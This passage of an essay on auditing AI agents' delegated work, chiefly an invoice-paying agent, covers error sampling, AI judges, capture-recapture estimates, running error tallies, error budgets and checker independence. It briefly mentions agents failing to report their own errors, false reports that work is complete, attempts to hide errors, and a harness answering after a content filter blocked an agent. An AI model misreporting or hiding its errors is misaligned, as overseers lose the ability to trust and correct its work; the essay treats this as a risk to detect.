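A company could create the same problem by accident. If reviewers catch 60% of the errors in a process with a 5% error rate, they report a rate of 3%. If next month's reviewer sees that figure and checks less, the reported rate falls again, even though the agent has not improved. It may be safer to withhold the rate from reviewers. When Lijo told the reviewer nothing about who had drafted the briefs, it checked every figure in all 20. A company should also not announce when it is planting errors, because reviewers who know may look harder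 than usual.

### Using AI judges to count errors

An AI judge could check all 500 invoices, so nobody would need to project from a sample. The company would still have to adjust its estimate for the errors the judge misses and the correct invoices it flags.

Queen and colleagues gave AI auditors sets of 50 claims from research reports, after falsifying 25 claims in each set. They scored the auditors by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are right. With the full record of the research, the best auditor scored 0.965. With only the report, it scored 0.268, so it missed most of the false claims. A judge that sees only an agent's own account of its work may likewise miss most of the errors.

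Half the claims in that test were false, but only 5% of the agent's invoices are wrong. Suppose a judge catches 96.5% of the wrong invoices and flags 3.5% of the correct ones, which would give an F1 of 0.965 in Queen and colleagues' test. In a month with 25 overpayments, it would flag about 24 of them and about 17 correct invoices. The flags would suggest an error rate of 8.2%. To correct this, the company can calculate

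error rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate),

which gives (8.2% − 3.5%) ÷ (96.5% − 3.5%), or about 5%. Measuring the false-alarm rate requires some test invoices that are known to be correct. Alternatively, a person can check every flag and discard the false ones, leaving only the missed errors to estimate.

A judge that edits the work can also introduce errors. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) had ten AI models review and correct 45 audit workpapers, the spreadsheets in which auditors document their tests. Some workpapers scored lower after a model had reviewed them. The most effective model, Claude Opus 5.5, raised the number that passed every check from 13 to 28 and cut the average share of failed checks from 12.7% to 5.4%, a net reduction of 57%. The checks covered only selected parts of each workpaper.

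Earlier grades can also bias an AI judge. Lijo cites one study in which judges stayed close to previous scores even after a warning to disregard them, and another in which AI code reviewers regained their ability to find problems only when researchers removed misleading information. A company that uses a second judge to check the first should hide the first judge's grades from the second.

### Comparing two reviewers

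Two reviewers who check the same work can estimate how many errors they both missed without planting any. The method, *capture-recapture*, comes from counting wild animals. A biologist marks the fish in one catch, releases them and estimates the population from the share of the next catch that has marks.

Suppose two reviewers separately check the same 400 invoices. One finds 12 overpayments, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second reviewer found six of the first reviewer's 12, which suggests a detection rate of 50%. If the second reviewer's 10 errors are half of all there are, then

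estimated total = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20.

Together the two reviewers found 16 different errors (12 + 10 − 6), which leaves four of the estimated 20 unseen. At $200 each, those four total $800. Twenty errors in 400 invoices is a rate of 5%, which projects to 25 errors and $5,000 for the month's 500 invoices.

The estimate is sensitive to chance when the lists are short. Five shared errors instead of six would raise it to 24, and seven would lower it to about 17.

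The calculation also assumes that the errors one reviewer finds are no easier for the other to find than the rest. That is rarely true. Suppose the invoices contain 40 errors. Twenty are obvious, and each reviewer catches 90% of them. The other 20 are on blurred scans, and each reviewer catches 10%. On average, each finds 20 errors and about 16 are on both lists, so the estimate is

20 × 20 ÷ 16.4 ≈ 24.

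Together, the reviewers have also found about 24 different errors. The method therefore estimates that they missed almost none, although 16 errors remain. The reviewers agree because they find the same easy errors, and this agreement makes their review look thorough.

The calculation leaves out errors that neither reviewer could find. For example, comparing bills with purchase orders cannot reveal an amount that is wrong in both. AI reviewers can also miss the same errors. In one of Queen and colleagues' tests, the report no longer included a warning that an agent had used the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three AI auditors missed the change, so comparing any two of their lists would have given no hint of it. Running one model twice is likely to be a poor substitute for two reviewers.

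Reviewers who discuss the invoices before they finish also end up with more errors in common, which lowers the estimate. The estimate can be too high if they look for different things. For example, if one concentrates on amounts and the other on duplicate bills, their lists will barely overlap.

When both reviewers work in the same way, a company should usually treat the estimate as a minimum. Comparing some payments with the suppliers' statements is a useful further check, because a statement can show that an amount is wrong even when the bill and the purchase order agree.

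## A running tally for delegated agent work

A company could combine the auditor's methods into a running tally that adds up an agent's errors over the year and compares the total with a fixed limit. No published trial appears to have tested this proposal.

### What each entry contains

Suppose a reviewer finds that the invoice agent paid a bill in full and missed a discount. The entry would have eight fields:

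| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | Invoice 1,482, paid March 12 |
| Error | Paid the price before the discount |
| Size | $200 |
| Direction | Overpayment |
| Cause | Agent read the subtotal instead of the amount due |
| How found | Random monthly sample |
| Corrected? | Yes, the supplier refunded it |
| Used by later work? | Yes, the agent copied the price into the supplier's price list |

The refund corrected the payment but not the price list, so the agent might accept the same wrong price next month. The last field is there to remind the reviewer to look for such effects. The "how found" field is needed because a reviewer can project errors from a random sample to the unchecked invoices, but not errors that a supplier happened to report.

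Corrected errors stay in the tally, as they do in an auditor's history of a client, because they show how often the agent makes mistakes.

Wang and colleagues traced errors to their origins in 95 failed runs, using a much longer record with 38 fields. That much detail is worth collecting only for serious errors, but two of their rules would suit a simple tally. Every claim about where something happened must cite a specific step in the run, so that someone else can check it. The record must also distinguish links between errors that the reviewer observed from links the reviewer only suspects. In a trial on 20 runs, their categories did not fit in 14 places, so a company should test its own list of causes on a few dozen errors before relying on it.

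The list of causes has to include faults outside the agent. In one set of 58 failed runs, 25 ended with an answer that no agent had written. A content filter had stopped the coordinating agent, and the program running the agents then produced an answer itself. The original labelers had blamed a different agent for 21 of these 25 failures. A company that made the same mistake would try to fix an agent that was not at fault.

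### Totals for small and unfound errors

Small errors go into the running subtotal described earlier, which becomes one entry on the list when it passes $2,500. Reviewers should note each error's cause as well as its amount.

Suppose they check a random 100 of the 500 invoices each month and recognize every overpayment in the sample. By the end of March they have found 15, and the company has corrected ten.

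| Tally at the end of March | Amount |
|---|---|
| 13 small overpayments, listed as one entry | $2,600 |
| Two more in the new subtotal | $400 |
| Estimate for overpayments nobody has found | $12,000 |
| **Errors made so far** | **$15,000** |
| Less ten corrected overpayments | −$2,000 |
| **Errors remaining** | **$13,000** |

The 15 overpayments came from a fifth of the invoices, so they project to $15,000, of which $12,000 is in invoices nobody checked. If a supplier later reports an error in one of the unchecked invoices, the reviewer should move its amount from the estimate to the list to avoid counting it twice.

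The tally also needs to record what reviewers examined, which invoices they left out and whether they finished the check. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, recommend a similar statement of scope for audits of AI agents. They cite a test in which the content of 298 web pages had changed but 294 of them had stayed the same length, so a check that compared only lengths would have missed nearly every change. Similarly, "All 500 invoices checked" would be misleading if someone had only confirmed that there were 500 payments.

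### The invoice agent's year

The agent makes 25 overpayments a month, which add $5,000 to the total. The company corrects about two-thirds of those that reviewers find. For simplicity, the table assumes that each month's sample contains exactly five overpayments.

| End of month | Errors made so far | Corrected so far | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | $20,000 | $2,600 | $17,400 |
| June | $30,000 | $4,000 | $26,000 |
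| August | $40,000 | $5,400 | $34,600 |
| September | $45,000 | $6,000 | $39,000 |
| October | $50,000 | $6,600 | $43,400 |
| November | $55,000 | $7,400 | $47,600 |
| December | $60,000 | $8,000 | $52,000 |

The total of errors made passes performance materiality ($37,500) in month 8 and overall materiality ($50,000) in month 11. The remaining error passes each limit a month later.

The company needs both totals. The remaining error determines whether the accounts are materially wrong, while the errors made show whether the agent is fit for the work. If the company found and corrected every error, its accounts would be right, but it would still be paying people to correct a faulty agent's work.

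A reviewer who compared only each month's new errors with the $37,500 limit would see the same $5,000 every month and never find a problem. The rollover test can miss an error that builds up over several years for the same reason.

Real samples would not contain exactly five overpayments every month. If reviewers had found 40 errors in the 800 invoices checked by the end of August, the 95% interval for the total would run from about $29,000 to $54,000, so the estimate could easily cross a limit a month or two early or late. A cautious company could act on a high estimate instead of the central one. In June the central estimate is $30,000, but the company can be 95% confident only that the total is below about $40,000, so it would act two months sooner.

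### What each crossing triggers

A limit is of little use unless people have agreed in advance what to do when the total reaches it. For the invoice agent, the company might set four:

| Crossing | When | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Subtotal of small errors passes $2,500 | March | List them and compare their causes |
| Errors made pass half of performance materiality ($18,750) | April | Double the monthly sample to 200 invoices |
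| Errors made pass performance materiality ($37,500) | August | Search for a shared cause, repair it and correct past errors |
| Errors made pass overall materiality ($50,000) | November | Pause the affected work |

The wider sample in April narrows the estimate and gives reviewers more errors to compare. To find the cause, they can sort the errors by supplier, document format and date. Suppose they discover in August that 80% of the overpayments came from missed discounts. The company can have a program search the 4,000 invoices paid so far for discounts, then recover the $32,000, leaving $8,000 from other causes. If the repair works, the agent adds $1,000 a month for the rest of the year, and no more than $12,000 of error remains in December.

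Retrying one of the failed invoices is a poor test of the repair. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models on the same tasks five times each. Agents that could complete a task often failed it on another attempt, even though the researchers kept conditions the same and reduced the models' randomness where they could. The company should test the repair on many invoices with discounts.

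By November, the agent has already made a material amount of error, so the pause at $50,000 is only a backstop. If the August search has found no cause after a few weeks, the company should pause the agent then. The pause can be limited to the kinds of invoice that go wrong. Before lifting it, the company should repair the cause, correct the past errors it can find, and check a new sample. As calculated earlier, 95 clean invoices in a row would give 95% confidence that the agent was within performance materiality.

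### Error budgets in software operations

Software companies already keep a comparable tally called an *error budget*, which is the amount of failure that a reliability target allows. A service with a target of 99.9% availability can be down for 0.1% of the time. In 30 days, that is

0.001 × 43,200 minutes = 43.2 minutes,

the monthly allowance in Google's *Availability Table*. One outage of 43.2 minutes uses up the budget, and so do 432 outages of six seconds. Google itself usually measures the share of requests that succeed, according to Google's *Embracing Risk*, because a worldwide service is nearly always working for somebody.

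*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets out how the team running a fictional game service must respond to errors. If the service receives a million requests in four weeks, a 99.9% target gives it a budget of 1,000 errors. If errors exceed that budget, the team stops releasing changes, apart from urgent repairs and security fixes, until the service meets its target again. Even within budget, an incident that uses more than 20% of the four-week budget requires a *postmortem*, a written analysis of what went wrong. The team must also give top priority to any class of outage that used more than 20% of the budget over the previous quarter.

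That last rule would improve the invoice agent's tally. A quarter of overall materiality is $12,500, and 20% of that is $2,500. Missed discounts alone cost $4,000 a month, so under the rule the search for a cause could start after January instead of in August, if reviewers recorded causes from the start.

Thurgood's four-week window transfers less well, because it moves forward continuously and old errors drop out. Google Cloud (2018) recommends a moving window because the team's response then depends less on the date of an outage. A moving window suits outages, which end, but an overpayment stays in the accounts until someone corrects it. In any four weeks the invoice agent overpays about $4,600. The company would never notice a problem if it compared this amount with the annual limit of $50,000, but would notice in the first month if it used one-thirteenth of the limit, about $3,850. The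 window therefore measures how fast errors are arriving, but a company still needs the year's total to know how much is wrong.

Stopping changes makes sense for Thurgood's service because changes cause roughly 70% of its outages. The invoice agent keeps making errors even when nobody changes it, and repairing it requires a change, so the company has to stop the agent's work instead. Either kind of stop can lead to new errors. Google Cloud warns that developers who keep building during a freeze may release a series of broken updates when it ends. If the invoice agent stops, staff have to pay 500 bills a month by hand, and they may also make mistakes if they have to hurry.

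Google's engineers also have more discretion than an auditor would. In an example from Google Cloud, one outage uses 70% of a 30-day budget, and other errors take the total over 100%. The engineers may still let releases continue if they judge that the problem is rare enough or that they have dealt with it adequately. An auditor could not drop an uncorrected misstatement from the list just because the company had fixed its cause.

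### Error budgets for agents

Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, propose giving AI agents an error budget:

budget = (1 − target success rate) × number of decisions.

As the error budget runs down, the company gives the agent less autonomy and has people review more of its work. This is close to the proposed tally, but it counts errors instead of adding up their sizes. With a 99% target, the invoice agent could make 60 errors a year and would reach that limit in March. With a 95% target, it could make 300, the number it actually makes, so its $60,000 of overpayments would stay within the error budget.

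A company can connect the two methods by dividing overall materiality by the average error. The $50,000 limit allows 250 overpayments of $200, which implies a target of about 95.8%. If the average overpayment rose to $400, the target would have to rise to 97.9%, so a budget based on error counts is safe only if someone keeps checking the average error size.

Telukunta and colleagues include invented actions, policy breaches and cost overruns in the same budget. Their three studies examined reported failures, software tools and public deployments, so they do not show whether reducing autonomy in this way prevents errors.

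### Work that has no common unit

Errors in most code, reports and customer messages cannot usefully be totaled in dollars, and there is no accepted substitute. *AgentSLA* (2025), which proposes a language for writing service agreements for agents, notes that the field lacks a clear and agreed model of agent quality.

When the errors are alike, a company can count them. If an agent writes 200 reports a year with 30 figures in each, a reviewer can check a random sample of the 6,000 figures and project the number of wrong ones, much as with invoices. Counts are misleading when some errors are far more serious than others. Rabanser and colleagues compare two file-management agents that both complete 80% of their tasks, but one occasionally misnames a folder while the other permanently deletes shared documents.

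To measure this difference, the researchers had an AI model score each error's severity from 0 to 10, then grouped the scores into three classes with different weights:

| Score | Class | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 5.5 | Low | 0.25 |
| Above 5.5, up to 8 | Medium | 0.5 |
| Above 8, up to 10 | High | 1.0 |

Scores below 1.5 are for events that are hardly errors and fall outside the three classes. Under the judging instructions, exposing personal data scores 6 to 8 and destroying data scores 8.5 to 10.

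Suppose an agent answers 1,000 customer messages a month. In March, 40 replies each contain a minor error that scores 2. In April, only 10 do, but another reply discloses a customer's medical details to a stranger and scores 7.

| Measure | March | April | Worse month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of errors | 40 | 11 | March |
| Errors by class | 40 low | 10 low, 1 medium | April, if one medium error requires action |
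| Total of the weights | 10 | 3 | March |
| Average weight per faulty reply | 0.25 | 0.27 | April, barely |

The weighted total gives the same misleading answer as the count, though it seems more sophisticated. Its weights imply that one disclosure of personal data is as bad as two minor errors. With a larger weight for disclosures, some larger number of typing mistakes would still equal one disclosure.

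Rabanser and colleagues reduce this problem by counting only the worst error in each task, so that a reply with 20 small mistakes cannot outweigh one with a severe mistake. The rule does not help across tasks, as the 40 replies in March show. The researchers also keep safety out of their overall reliability score and treat any decline in safety as a separate constraint, because an average could hide rare catastrophic failures.

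For most companies, a separate limit for each class of error would be easier to defend than a weighted total. For the customer-service agent, the limits might be 50 minor errors a month, three moderate ones and no severe ones. Managers can discuss whether 50 is too many without first agreeing how many typing mistakes equal a breach of privacy. Grouping errors into classes loses some detail, since errors that score 1.5 and 5.5 both count as low, but the original descriptions remain in the tally.

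Some errors should never go into a total with others, because a single case requires a response:

- disclosure of personal or confidential data
- deletion of data that has no backup
- a payment or purchase that nobody authorized
- a breach of the law or of a safety rule
- a false report that work is complete, or an attempt to hide an error.

These need their own list and a named person to investigate each one. A company can still count them to see whether they are becoming more common, but it should not offset one against any number of perfect replies.

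Repair time is sometimes a better common unit than severity points. If an agent adds 30 duplicate functions to a program, and each takes 20 minutes to remove, the tally rises by ten hours. The company could review the agent's work more closely at 40 hours and stop assigning it new features to build at 80. Hours can be meaningfully added together, and managers understand them. Repair time does not measure harm to people outside the company, so the errors on the separate list would stay there even if a programmer could fix them in five minutes.

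### Who should keep the tally

An agent may fail to report its own errors, so the tally should not depend on the agent's account. Reviewers should add any errors the agent does report, but they should never remove an entry or reduce an estimate because the agent says all went well.

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit's independence from 0 to 3 in three respects: who controls the auditor, how much technology the auditor shares with the agent, and who could have altered the evidence. The lowest of the three grades applies to the whole audit. An audit by a firm with no ties to the company would therefore get a zero if it relied on the agent's own account of its work.

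Someone in finance who does not manage the invoice agent could keep its tally, provided their bonus does not depend on how many invoices it processes. The best evidence would come from bank records and suppliers' statements, because the agent cannot change them. The agent provider's logs are weaker, because the provider could alter them, but they are better than the agent's own summary.

A second AI model could check every invoice, but it might misread the same ones. If the agent errs with probability *p*, the checker would err on its own with the same probability, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, then

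probability that both are wrong = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

With *p* at 5%, the two models would both be wrong on the following number of invoices in a year:

| Correlation | Invoices both get wrong | Value at $200 each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | $3,000 |
| 0.5 | 158 | $31,500 |
| 1 | 300 | $60,000 |

Adding checkers does not solve the problem. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that if every pair has a correlation of 0.5, no number of checkers is equivalent to more than two independent ones. They cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families amounted to roughly two independent votes.

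The paper also estimates that a conventional internal audit, with a human team, a second agent and the provider's logs, would reveal only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. That figure is calculated, not measured in real audits, and it assumes, for example, that 90% of the second agent's misses have a cause it shares with the first. The general point about shared errors does not depend on those values. A company that uses an AI checker should choose one from a different model family and have people recheck some of the invoices it passes.

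### Objections to a tally

The first objection is that the checking costs too much. If checking an invoice takes five minutes, checking 1,200 of the agent's invoices a year takes 100 hours, or $5,000 at $50 an hour. That is good value if the agent is overpaying by $60,000, but less so if it is overpaying by only $1,000. Performance materiality calls for a sample of 384 invoices a year, which would take 32 hours and cost $1,600. A company could start with the larger sample and reduce it once the agent had a good record.

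Reviewers' attention may be scarcer than money. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), a paper on software agents, treats autonomy as drawing on three company budgets: money, risk and human attention. A task that an agent can do cheaply may still be a bad one to delegate if its results take too long to verify. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, go further and argue that supervising agents erodes the skills it requires, because people who no longer do the work lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes.

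The position paper draws on earlier research and does not examine tallies. Carefully checking a small sample should be less tiring than approving every step, although it could also become routine. The company could adopt two of the paper's suggestions by rotating its reviewers and having them keep up their skills, for instance by paying some invoices themselves.

Another objection is that a tally makes guesses look more precise than they are. A manager who reads that the agent has made $40,000 of error may not realize that reviewers found only $8,000 of it and estimated the rest. The tally should show the known and estimated amounts separately, round the estimate and give its range. It should also include the reviewers' detection rate, if the company has measured it, because the estimate will be too low if they miss errors. The total is too imprecise for fine distinctions, such as between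 $37,000 and $38,000, but that is not a reason to prefer a list of found errors, which treats the unfound ones as zero.

Fixed limits also tempt people to stay just below them. Suppliers may overcharge by less than the threshold, and a manager who wants to avoid a pause could argue that certain errors do not count. Rabanser and colleagues similarly warn that people may improve reliability scores without fixing the underlying failures. The running subtotal removes most of the benefit of splitting an error into small pieces, because the pieces still add up. Reviewers can also look for clusters of errors just below a threshold and for a total that stops short of the limit year after year.

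Disputes over what counts toward the tally are harder to prevent. Thurgood's policy lets a team continue normal work if another team caused the outage, and sends disagreements about the calculation to the chief technology officer. For the invoice agent, a $200 overpayment costs the company the same whether the model, the scanner or the supplier's bill was at fault. The company should record the cause but keep the amount in the total. Someone other than the agent's manager should settle any dispute.

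The most serious objection is that a tally reacts too late to rare large failures, such as a single $60,000 payment to a fraudster. Such failures need checks that can stop a payment before it leaves the bank. Aviation also treats catastrophic failures separately. Rabanser and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration has a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and an airline's good record on minor faults cannot make up for missing it.
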